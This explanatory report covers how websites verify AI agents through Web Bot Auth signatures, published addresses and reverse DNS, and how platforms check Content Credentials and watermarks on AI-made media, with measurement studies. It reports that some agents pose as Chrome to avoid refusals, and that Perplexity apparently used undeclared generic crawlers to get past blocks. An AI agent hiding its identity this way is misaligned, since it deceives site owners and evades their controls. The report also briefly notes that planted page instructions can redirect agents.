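# Getting Receiving Systems to Verify AI Agent Identity and Provenance

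## What does it mean to verify an AI agent or its output?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, such as reading web pages, filling in forms and placing orders, often on systems that belong to other people. Verifying an agent means testing a claim about it, most often that a particular company runs it, against evidence that an impostor could not easily produce. Verifying an AI system's output, such as a picture, means testing a claim about where the output came from. Whoever receives the request or output has to do the checking, because even if a company signs everything its agents send, the signatures don't protect a shop that never checks them.

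Suppose an online shop's server receives an order for headphones from software that claims to be a well-known company's agent. At first the server has only a name, in a line of text called the User-Agent string, and whoever writes the software can put any name there. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reported in its *AI Traffic Report* that 7.9 million requests falsely used the name ChatGPT-User and 16.4 million falsely used the name of Meta's agent. But the highest rate of impersonation it found, for Perplexity's crawler, was just under 2.4%. By that count, a shop that refused every request bearing a famous name would mostly be refusing genuine requests.

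### Signers, keys and certificates

The shop is the relying party here, meaning the system that receives a request, message, certificate or file and decides how to treat it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a separate term in its digital identity *Glossary*, verifier, for the party that does the testing. A shop can do its own testing or rely on a contractor's result.

The signer is the party that attaches a cryptographic signature to what it sends. It holds two related numbers, a private key that it keeps to itself and a public key that it can hand to anyone. Its software feeds the private key and the message into a formula and gets out a short string of data, the signature. The relying party then runs a second formula, with the public key:

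Sign(private key, message) → signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) → true or false

The signature check returns true only if someone signed exactly that message with the matching private key. If even one character changes, it returns false. With a password, the shop would have to know the secret and could leak it. Here the shop needs only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so stealing it wouldn't let anyone forge a signature.

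A public key does not by itself identify its owner, so something has to tie it to a name. One way is a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for such ties, binds a public key to a domain name and signs the result. Alternatively, the signer can publish its public keys at a web address it controls, where relying parties can fetch them. Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard by which automated clients sign their web requests, works this way. It still depends on certificates, because the shop can confirm that it has reached the right address only by checking the certificate of the site that answers.

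### Four steps from signature to protection

A signature protects the shop only if the agent presents it and the shop obtains the right public key, checks the signature with that key, and acts on the result. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

Many agents give receiving systems no identity to verify. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents that drive a browser, notes that many use Chromium, the software underneath several ordinary browsers, and send its generic User-Agent string. Their User-Agent strings and network addresses look like those of human users. Some agents never identify themselves, so a voluntary scheme like Web Bot Auth does not cover them.

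A mistake in handling the key can make a receiving system attribute a valid signature to the wrong sender. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current text of the Web Bot Auth draft, describes one way this can happen. An attacker publishes a key at its own address and sends the shop an ordinary signed request, so the shop fetches the key and stores it. The attacker then signs an order with the same key but gives the famous company's address as its own. If the shop files keys by serial label alone, it finds the stored key, accepts the signature, and credits the order to the famous company. The company cannot detect or stop this because the shop never fetches the company's list of keys. The shop can prevent the attack by storing each key together with the address it came from.

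Besides applying the formula, the shop has to check whether the signature has expired and what it covers. Under the draft, a signature may cover only the name of the receiving site, the signer's address, and a few details such as the dates. Anyone who obtains such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Such a signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains the order form's contents, unless the signer adds a digest, a short fingerprint of those contents. A shop could therefore receive an order for forty pairs of headphones with a valid signature when the agent had asked for one pair.

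The shop then has to act on what it finds. From here on, checking means testing a signature or credential to learn whether the result is valid, invalid or undetermined. Enforcement means treating a failed or missing check differently from a passed one, for example by refusing the order, warning the customer or allowing only small purchases. A server that logs a signature as invalid but still ships the headphones has checked the signature but not enforced the result. Meunier and Major's draft deliberately leaves each site to decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

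Some sites already accept or refuse agents based on evidence other than signatures. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent requests from a campus network under the name Claude-User, which belongs to Anthropic's page fetcher, and selected 180 pages that refused them. When Anthropic's real fetcher requested the same pages, it received 77% of them. The real fetcher used the same name but connected from a network address in the range that Anthropic publishes. It also ran on different client software, so the address may not explain the whole difference, though it is the likelier cause.

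### When the check gives no answer

Meunier and Major ask a relying party to distinguish three results of a signature check. The signature is valid if it and the key pass every test. It is invalid if the formula, the covered parts, the key or the dates fail. It is undecided if the relying party lacks the information to decide, typically because the signer's list of keys did not load.

An undecided result, where the shop cannot complete the check, is awkward to handle. If the shop fails open, meaning that it lets the request through, an impostor can get in by naming an address that never answers. If it fails closed, meaning that it refuses the request, it loses sales when someone else has an outage. When one agent company's key server goes down, every request from its agents becomes undecided at every shop whose stored copy of the keys expires during the outage. For the rollout period, Meunier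 and Major advise doing neither, and instead treating an undecided result as one of the signals a site uses to judge automated traffic.

They also distinguish two failures that look alike to the shop. If the list of keys loads but the key is missing from it, the signer has withdrawn the key, and the shop should stop accepting it. If the list does not load, the shop can't tell whether the key has been withdrawn and should keep its stored copy, because otherwise any outage would cancel a company's keys everywhere.

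An order with no signature has not failed a check, because there was nothing to check. Meunier and Major hold that a relying party learns nothing from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, an honest agent that does not sign, or someone hiding their identity. They are right about the evidence, but the shop still needs a policy for unsigned orders. If it refuses bad signatures but accepts unsigned orders based on the name they give, an impostor can leave the signature off.

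Agents that identify themselves honestly can also avoid being refused by claiming to be an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues found that when sites refused software that declared an AI agent's name, 61% of the refusals disappeared if the same software called itself Chrome instead. On a home connection, 69% disappeared.

### What a valid signature settles

Suppose the shop has a valid signature that leads back to the famous company's web address. The signature establishes at most who operates the agent, not for whom it acts, what it may do, or whether it behaves well. People tend to treat these four questions as one.

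According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the message. It does not establish who runs the agent. The shop must already know whose address it is, because a swindler can register a similar-looking domain, publish a key there and produce equally valid signatures. The signature also need not reveal which model or configuration is in use. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated as four separate kinds of identity. They add that a model card, a developer's description of a trained model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

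Verifying who operates an agent does not establish whom it acts for, as a recent American case shows. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from its site, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw it out on August 4, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer and not Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September. The ruling concerns two computer-access statutes at an early stage of the lawsuit, so it does not settle who is generally responsible for an agent's mistakes. But the operator and the customer were separate parties, and a signature from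 Perplexity would have identified only Perplexity.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can carry its user's identity. The agent can impersonate the user, for instance by working through the user's own browser session, in which case the shop has no sign that an agent is involved. Or the user can delegate authority to the agent. The shop then receives a token, a digital pass that names both the user and the agent, which leaves a record of who did what. Many organisations do not yet give their agents separate identities. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% do, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys.

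Verifying an agent's identity does not establish what the agent is allowed to do. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), binding an identity establishes who acts on whose behalf, delegation limits the agent's authority, and the receiving service still has to enforce those limits. The payment industry has built separate protocols for identity and authorisation. As *Provable Authority* (2026) describes them, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the merchant, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in signed mandates tied to the contents of the transaction. In the headphones example, the shop would want both. It might also want to know that the authorisation is still valid, since a genuine grant can be out of date. The protocol that *Provable Authority* proposes therefore looks up an agent's authority in the organisation's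 current records each time someone relies on it.

A signature is least useful for verifying that an agent will behave well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker who plants instructions in a page that the agent reads may also be able to redirect the agent without touching its keys, leaving its signatures valid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly treats reliability as a separate claim from identity and authority. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa take a similar approach in their joint "know-your-agent" plan, which has separate items for linking each agent to a validated operator, assessing it against behavioural requirements and monitoring its transactions afterwards (*Ant International, Mastercard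 and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability*, Business Wire, 2026).

### The origin of content

The checks described so far apply to requests. AI output raises a separate question of provenance, meaning where a file came from and what happened to it on the way. The main attempt to establish provenance is Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a media file of how it was made and edited. The cryptography and the four steps are the same, but the relying party is now whoever receives the file, perhaps years later and through many hands. The sender's identity may also have nothing to do with the file's origin. For example, an agent with valid signatures can upload a product photo of unknown origin to the shop, and a person using no agent can upload a model-generated picture with a valid record that a model made it. A record of origin also doesn't make a picture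 accurate, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Who does the checking

The internet has faced this problem at least three times before, and the same party did not always do the checking. In email, the receiving mail server checks the sender's domain using a list of permitted sending servers (SPF), a signature on the message (DKIM) and a policy for messages that fail both (DMARC). In HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the browser checks the website's certificate for the user before it shows the page. Certificate transparency (CT) records issued certificates in public append-only logs. The browser checks that a certificate is in the logs, and the people who read the logs look for certificates that a certificate authority should never have issued.

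With HTTPS, the visitor's software checks the site, but when an AI agent makes a request, the site has to check the visitor's software. Meunier and Major's draft lets the site do this itself or leave it to an intermediary, such as a content delivery network (CDN), that handles traffic for many sites and can check agents for all of them.

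## How does a website verify an agent today, and how many do?

A website can check an agent's signature, or it can check whether the request came from a network address that the agent's operator has published. The best measurement so far suggests that most popular sites act on neither check, and that the rest probably rely on the address.

Cloudflare, a content delivery network, published the proposal for the signature method, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025 and built it into its own service that July, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026. Meunier and Major wrote the draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which checks agents for its customers, and Major works at Google, which runs agents.

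### A signed request, step by step

Take the headphones order again. The agent's software adds three header fields, which are lines of information that travel ahead of a request's contents. (The User-Agent string is another such line.)

| Header field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the company publishes its public keys |
| Signature-Input | What the signature covers, when it begins and expires, and which key made it |
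| Signature | The signature itself |

Before signing, the software gathers the covered details into a short text. In simplified form, the least that the draft allows looks like this:

```
site addressed:     shop.example
keys published at:  agent.example
signed at:          12:00
expires at:         12:01
key label:          (fingerprint of the public key)
purpose:            web-bot-auth
```

The agent has to sign the address of its key list along with the shop's name, so nobody can swap in another company's address afterwards. The key label is a fingerprint computed from the key, so the operator can't choose it and the shop can confirm that a key matches its label. The purpose line lets the shop reject signatures that the same company made for something else.

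The shop learns the key list's address only when the first request arrives. It fetches the list from a fixed location on the agent company's site over an encrypted connection, picks the key whose label matches, and uses it to run the verification formula. It keeps a copy so it doesn't have to fetch the list again for later requests.

The fetch carries some risk for the shop because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could trick the shop's server into contacting a machine inside the shop's network, or a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major therefore advise sites to limit the file's size, the number of keys and the waiting time, and to refuse private network addresses. They also forbid sites to follow automatic redirects when fetching keys.

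Looking up keys by address and label together stops an attacker from signing in a famous company's name. It also keeps honest companies distinct, since two of them may publish the same key, and a shop that recognises the key under one address learns nothing about the company at the other. Because the address is the lasting identity, a company can replace its key and still be recognised. It publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one.

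The address in the header is only a claim until the shop has fetched the list of keys and found one that verifies the signature. Until then, Meunier and Major forbid sites to base any rule on the address. A shop that admitted every request naming OpenAI's address without checking the signature would be repeating the mistake of trusting the User-Agent string.

Passing the check does not show that any AI is involved, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity as easily as a language model can (Xu and Li, 2026, *Proof-of-Agentness*). Meunier and Major aim only to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before. An operator with a bad reputation can still abandon its address and move to a new one.

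### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The short text above names the shop but not the order, so anyone who copies the signature can use it for any other request to the shop until it expires. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but any intermediary that decrypts the traffic can read it, and the signature may end up in a log file.

The agent can limit what a signature is valid for by making it cover more of the request. The signature can cover the method, which separates reading a page from submitting a form, and the path, which names the page. It can also cover the page's full address, but it then fails if an intermediary rearranges that address on the way. Meunier and Major left the digest, which protects the order's contents, optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and computing a digest would force agents to hold back contents they would otherwise send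 as they go.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, published the headers of a signed request that ChatGPT's agent sent in August 2025. The signature covered the site, the method, the path and the address of OpenAI's keys, and it expired after an hour. It did not cover the request's contents, so anyone who copied the signature could have repeated the same action on the same page for up to an hour, even with different contents.

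Shorter signature lifetimes help. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, far less than the draft's 24 hours, because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before, as Rijo notes. A site can check for reuse if each signature carries a one-time number, as the one Willison published did. But the site's servers then need a shared record of used numbers, or two of them could accept copies of the same signature at the same moment. A site can also refuse a request and list what it wants signed, and the agent can sign again on those terms.

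The draft offers less protection against a stolen key because it has no way to revoke one. The company can delete the key from its list, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's copy of the list expires, and the company has no channel for warning sites. The draft's sample list lets sites keep their copies for 86,400 seconds, or one day. Meunier and Major name short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes work against copied signatures, but a thief who has the key can keep making new ones.

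### The older checks

Sites could check a crawler's name long before signatures. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) lists two older methods that sites still use alongside signatures: published address ranges and the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.

A website can't verify an agent by its User-Agent string alone. Gary Illyes of Google says it takes 30 seconds to fake the name of Google's search crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*).

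A network address is better evidence, because the site sends its reply to that address and an impostor elsewhere wouldn't receive it. An operator publishes the address ranges its agents use, and the site checks the request's address against them. But many operators rent machines from cloud platforms, which reassign addresses from one customer to another. Buying a dedicated range is expensive, and Meunier and Major warn that it may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

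Reverse DNS verification takes two lookups. The site first looks up the name listed for the sender's IP address and checks that it ends in the operator's domain. Whoever controls the address can list any name there, so the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address, which only the domain's owner can arrange.

| Evidence | How an impostor could pass | What it demands of an honest agent |
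|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | Type the name | Nothing |
| Published addresses | Rent a machine inside a range that the operator shares with others | Stable addresses, ideally its own |
| Reverse DNS | Gain control of the operator's domain records | Stable addresses and matching records |
| Signature | Steal a key, or copy a signature before it expires | A key, a published list and software that signs |

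Of the four, only the signature gives strong evidence without tying the agent to particular addresses, so a small operator on rented machines can use it on the same terms as Google.

### Who signs

Meunier and Major let each operator decide whether to sign. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of December 31, 2025, and found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Seven of the 30 published stable User-Agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like names and home or local network connections, which made them look like human visitors. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or websites by default that they were dealing with an AI. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may disclose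 more than their documentation shows.

By late 2026, at least four large companies signed some of their agents' traffic. OpenAI is the clearest case. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, the browser ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers signs its outbound requests with the three header fields described above. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in its public bot directory, marks the agent as verified and gives the address of its keys.

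Google started later and still calls its signing experimental. Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation shows that it added a new name, Google-Agent, on March 20, 2026, and instructions for checking its signatures on May 4. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, only a subset of Google-Agent's requests carry a signature. A site that refused unsigned requests under that name would turn away genuine ones. In a warning that Search Engine Journal quoted in full, Google tells site owners to keep relying on network addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings for now.

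Around October 12, 2026, DataDome began seeing signatures on some requests from Meta's Muse assistant and from one of Meta's search crawlers. Muse browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and it had not previously identified itself. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Jérôme Segura of DataDome described the volume as still relatively small and gave no figure. Meta has not announced the signatures, and at the end of October its public documentation mentioned only checks by network address.

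The fourth company is Amazon, whose Bedrock AgentCore service runs agents for other businesses. Rijo reports that the service signs browser traffic with its own key, and that keys for individual customers are planned. Until then, a shop can tell from a valid signature that a request came through Amazon, but not which business sent it.

Many agents still don't sign their requests. *FP-Agent* lists four of the seven agents it studied (Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern) as not taking part in Web Bot Auth. OpenAI signs requests from agents on its servers but not from Atlas, its browser, which runs on customers' computers. A likely reason is that any customer could copy a signing key shipped inside a program. Agents on personal computers also have no published IP address to check instead, so a site has little to verify them by.

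### Who checks

Companies that handle traffic for many websites do most of the signature checking. According to Google's instructions, the major bot-detection services, content delivery networks and web firewalls support Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare validates signatures across its network. Rijo lists the website host Vercel and the online shop platform Shopify among the companies that have added support. DataDome added Meta's signatures to its service soon after noticing them.

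A site can also verify agents itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek did. Its engineers wrote a check for their own gateway, the software through which requests enter their systems, and published the mistakes to avoid. They warn against including the query (the part of a web address after the question mark) when rebuilding the path, putting a second pair of quotation marks around a value that already has them, and assuming that signed details always come in the same order, when the request itself specifies the order. Any of these mistakes makes the text that the site rebuilds differ from the text that the agent signed, so a genuine signature fails. SeatGeek found its errors by running real requests from ChatGPT's agent through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the results.

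A product's support for verification doesn't show how many sites use it. An outsider can't easily count them, because a site that checks a signature may return the same page as one that ignores it. Agent companies can see a little more, because every checker has to fetch their keys. But a content delivery network can fetch the keys once for all the sites behind it, so even OpenAI's logs would undercount the sites that benefit.

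### What popular sites do when an agent gives its name

Researchers can measure whether a site treats a program differently when it claims to be a known agent. Chen and colleagues did this in October 2026, starting from the 10,000 most popular domains in a public ranking. Their program repeatedly requested each site's home page and up to two inner pages under different names. The machine, network and software stayed the same, and in nearly every case only the User-Agent string changed.

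Websites can fail or change for reasons unrelated to such a test, so the researchers sent requests as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random point in every round. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded and the request under another name got an error, a block page or no response. After they excluded domains that served no ordinary page and merged duplicates, 4,705 sites remained.

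| Name given | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra request) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic's page fetcher) | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User (Perplexity's page fetcher) | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI's page fetcher) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic's training crawler) | 27.8% |

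When the researchers retried the refused pages four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. AI companies were not the only targets, since sites refused the false Googlebot about as often as the false ChatGPT-User. Sites were reacting to a well-known automated name that the sender could not prove was its own.

The test with Anthropic's real fetcher supports that reading. Of the pages that had refused the imitation, the fetcher received 77%, skipped 14% because of the sites' stated rules for bots, and was blocked on only 2%. It also received 95% of 60 pages that had accepted the imitation.

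By a rough estimate, around 14% of popular sites, or one in seven, distinguish the real Claude-User from an imitation and act on the difference. This is because 17.7% of sites refused requests that claimed to be Claude-User without proof, and the real one got through in about 77% of those cases. The estimate mixes sites with pages and rests on a single company's fetcher. It probably reflects address checks more than signatures, because the real fetcher's published address was the likelier reason that sites let it in. Roughly four in five sites gave the imitation the same page as Chrome, so they either did not test the name or did nothing with the result.

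The study requested public pages and left out login, cart and search pages. A shop has little reason to check who is reading its product descriptions, but it might be stricter at the checkout, which the study did not measure.

Refusal rates also depend on where the request comes from. Between 13.4% and 22.7% of sites refused requests using the AI names from a home connection, compared with 6.6% to 16.4% from an Australian data centre. Among sites ranked between 10,000 and one million in popularity, only 7.8% to 10.9% refused page fetchers that act for a user, but about a fifth still refused training crawlers.

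Few of these decisions seem to come from individual site owners. Two content delivery networks, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49% of the sites but account for 75% of the refusals. In 88% of the cases where a site refused one of the page fetchers, its robots.txt file, which lists the bots that may visit, did not forbid that fetcher, so an agent that checked the file first would have had no warning.

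### The price of an honest name

An agent that cannot prove who it is gets refused more often if it identifies itself honestly, since most of these refusals disappear when the same software calls itself Chrome. The rest remain because some sites also check the software itself and refuse anything that isn't a complete browser, whatever it calls itself.

An agent that drives a full browser has even more to gain by not identifying itself. Chen and colleagues tested 1,028 sites that accepted such a browser under the name Chrome. When they changed only the name, to ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused it. A site that checks only the name can't tell when an agent falsely claims to be Chrome. Even an invented bot name did better than the well-known one, with a refusal rate of 5.7%.

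*FP-Agent* found the same incentive when it sent seven agents to a test site with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots switched on. The controls completely stopped only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory, which suggests that it was caught because it identified itself.

Some companies have acted in line with this incentive. Staufer and colleagues report that Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around blocks, and that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Avoiding refusals may not be the only motive, because some pages may display properly only in browsers they recognise. But when a site refuses agents whose names it can't verify, operators learn that giving a name gets their agents refused.

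Identifying an agent openly disadvantages some operators more than others. A company that publishes its own IP addresses can identify its agent and still get access, as Anthropic mostly did with its fetcher. Someone running an open-source agent such as Browser Use at home has no such proof. Signatures could provide it, since a key costs far less than a block of addresses. But a signature from an unknown operator doesn't give the site a reason to admit the agent, though it does let the site recognise the operator next time.

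OpenAI's agent avoids the problem by identifying itself in signature headers rather than in its User-Agent string. The request that Willison published carried a valid-looking set of signature headers, but its User-Agent string named Chrome. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes the same combination. A site that checks signatures can identify OpenAI, while a site that ignores those headers sees what appears to be an ordinary browser and has no well-known agent name to block. Sites that don't check signatures therefore lose the one clue they used to have, the agent's name in the User-Agent string.

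## Do platforms check where AI-made content came from?

Large social platforms now look for marks of AI origin in the files people upload, but they miss many of them and usually discard the record afterwards. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) uploaded 17 AI-made files to four platforms in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark, but the researchers found a label on only 36 of the 59 posts. The most elaborate of these marks is Content Credentials, specified by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

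### How a Content Credential works

Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street and adds a manifest, C2PA's term for the signed record, to the file. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest contains statements about the picture, a claim that lists those statements, and a signature on the claim. Every manifest must include a statement of what the signer did, such as creating or editing the picture, and a statement that ties the manifest to the file.

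The tie is a hash of the file's data, which works like the digest of an order's contents and changes if the data change at all. The generator leaves out the part of the file that the manifest occupies, because otherwise adding the manifest would change the hash. In simplified form, the record looks like this:

```
statement 1:  an AI model created this picture
statement 2:  hash of the picture's data
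claim:        hash of statement 1, hash of statement 2
signature:    Sign(generator's private key, claim)
```

If someone repaints part of the street, the picture's data no longer match the hash in statement 2. If they replace that hash, statement 2 no longer matches the claim. If they correct the claim as well, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one without the generator's private key. They could sign with their own key, but the record would name a different signer.

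An editing program that supports the standard can add a second manifest that lists the original picture as its parent, so the file includes a record of its history. These records have to last much longer than the signatures on web requests, but the certificate behind a signature eventually expires. The signer can therefore add a time-stamp from a trusted service, showing that the record existed while the certificate was still valid. Without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

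Anyone can create a key and a certificate, so a checker also needs a list of signers to trust. C2PA keeps its own list of certificate authorities, separate from the one browsers use for websites. Getting onto the earlier interim list took little more than emailing in a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026). C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026. Kaptur reports that only cameras and programs that have passed C2PA's conformance program, which sets rules for handling keys and building manifests, can now produce signatures that validate as trusted. Even then, the check establishes who signed the statements, not whether they are true.

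### What a viewer should show

C2PA publishes advice for the makers of viewers, meaning any website or program that displays the file.

| Result of the check | What C2PA advises |
|---|---|
| Record intact, signature valid, signer trusted | Show a small icon that opens a summary of who signed and when |
| Record intact, signature valid, signer not on a supported list | Show the record with a warning that the viewer can't verify the signer |
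| Record damaged, or hash does not match the file | Hide the record, or report a problem with it |

A viewer that hides a damaged provenance record makes the file look the same as one with no record, so it checks the record without enforcing the result. If a viewer does display data from an invalid record, the C2PA specification requires it to warn people and not to attribute the data to the signer.

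Failed checks often have innocent causes, which helps explain this leniency. If a camera signs a picture and the photographer then brightens it in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the hash no longer matches. C2PA expects this to happen often until more software supports the standard. Its guidance suggests that a viewing program might still show the camera's record, with a warning that the history is incomplete. But the same guidance gives a failed hash as a reason to hide the record, so two programs could both follow it and treat the same photo differently.

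*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, points out that anyone can paste the icon onto a picture to make it look as if it has a record. C2PA therefore advises viewing software to show the icon outside the picture.

### How files lose their records

Social platforms commonly show people a smaller or more compressed copy of what a user uploaded. The copy may look identical, but its data are different, so the original hash can't match. If a platform copied the old manifest into the new file, the check would fail. To preserve the history, the platform would have to check the old manifest and also sign a new one that names the upload as the parent and records the re-encoding.

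A screenshot loses the record because it makes a new file from what is on the screen, which doesn't include the manifest. Saving a file can also lose it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which the download button kept the Content Credentials but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" lost them. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that cropping also removed the data that platforms look for. C2PA acknowledges in its security notes that the standard doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record.

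An invisible watermark can survive some of this because it consists of slight changes to the picture itself. In C2PA's scheme, the signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark. Someone with a copy of the picture that lacks the manifest can then run a detector to extract the identifier and use it to fetch the manifest. Because the copy's data no longer match the original hash, the viewing software should indicate that it found the manifest through a watermark.

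If there is no watermark, a checker can compute a content fingerprint and search a repository for pictures with a similar one. The fingerprint describes the picture itself, so it stays nearly the same when the file is compressed. These matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them.

Both methods need a stored copy of the manifest and a way to find it. C2PA does not run a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a checker should find the right repository. A watermark can also work without a manifest. For example, Google's SynthID marks a picture as the output of a generator that uses SynthID. OpenAI now has a public page that checks images and audio for both Content Credentials and SynthID, but it can identify only content from OpenAI's tools.

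### What happened to marked files on upload

In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials issued by OpenAI (a record of its origin), and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. None of the platforms kept this record or let users see it. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description users had to open, and the label read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

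In a larger test the same month, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled the output of its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures began with the generators, because Meta's didn't appear to add Content Credentials. It instead used a plain tag defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some images with this tag, but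 LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's.

Rijsbosch and colleagues used a wider range of generators. On September 21, 2026, they asked ten tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. They posted these from an empty account, checked for labels after 24 hours and downloaded the posts where they could. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

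| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The two tests used different files, and the September test was small and ran from a single account, so the table can't show exactly how much any platform improved. Neither test shows that platforms reliably act on a valid record. Eleven of the September files carried Content Credentials that a public verification tool could read, and platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads of those files. TikTok, which says it reads Content Credentials, labelled neither of the two OpenAI files.

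A label doesn't show that the platform tested a signature, either. TikTok labelled the image from Meta's generator, which had only the plain tag, and anyone can add such a tag to a file or delete it. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. YouTube may have caught it with its own detection system, introduced in May 2026.

Most of the marks were gone from the files the researchers downloaded again. OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect the rest, probably the SynthID watermarks, which only four of the 17 original files had. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file, including a signed one. YouTube did so for some videos.

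Platforms labeled ordinary posts less often than the test files. The same researchers searched the four platforms for words such as "war" and "police" and examined 400 of the posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning fabrications that a viewer could take for real, and found a platform label on 14 of them. They may have missed the most convincing fakes. The posted files may have lost their marks before upload, or never had any.

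### Where the information appears

TikTok and X put all their AI labels directly on the post. Of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, 60% on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away, which someone scrolling through short videos is unlikely to open. Labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can indicate what kind of evidence prompted them, and YouTube sometimes adds a note such as "Info from OpenAI". These labels still give much less information than the summary of signer and date that C2PA recommends.

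Other products mostly write records. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its photos, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe's editing programs add Content Credentials too. The same paper reports that browsers are adding verification. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes Google's plan to use the records to identify AI-made images in search results, but Google had given no firm date. People can inspect a full record by uploading the file to a separate site, such as the Verify tool run by the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, but that figure doesn't show how many people see a record.

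### What a missing record means

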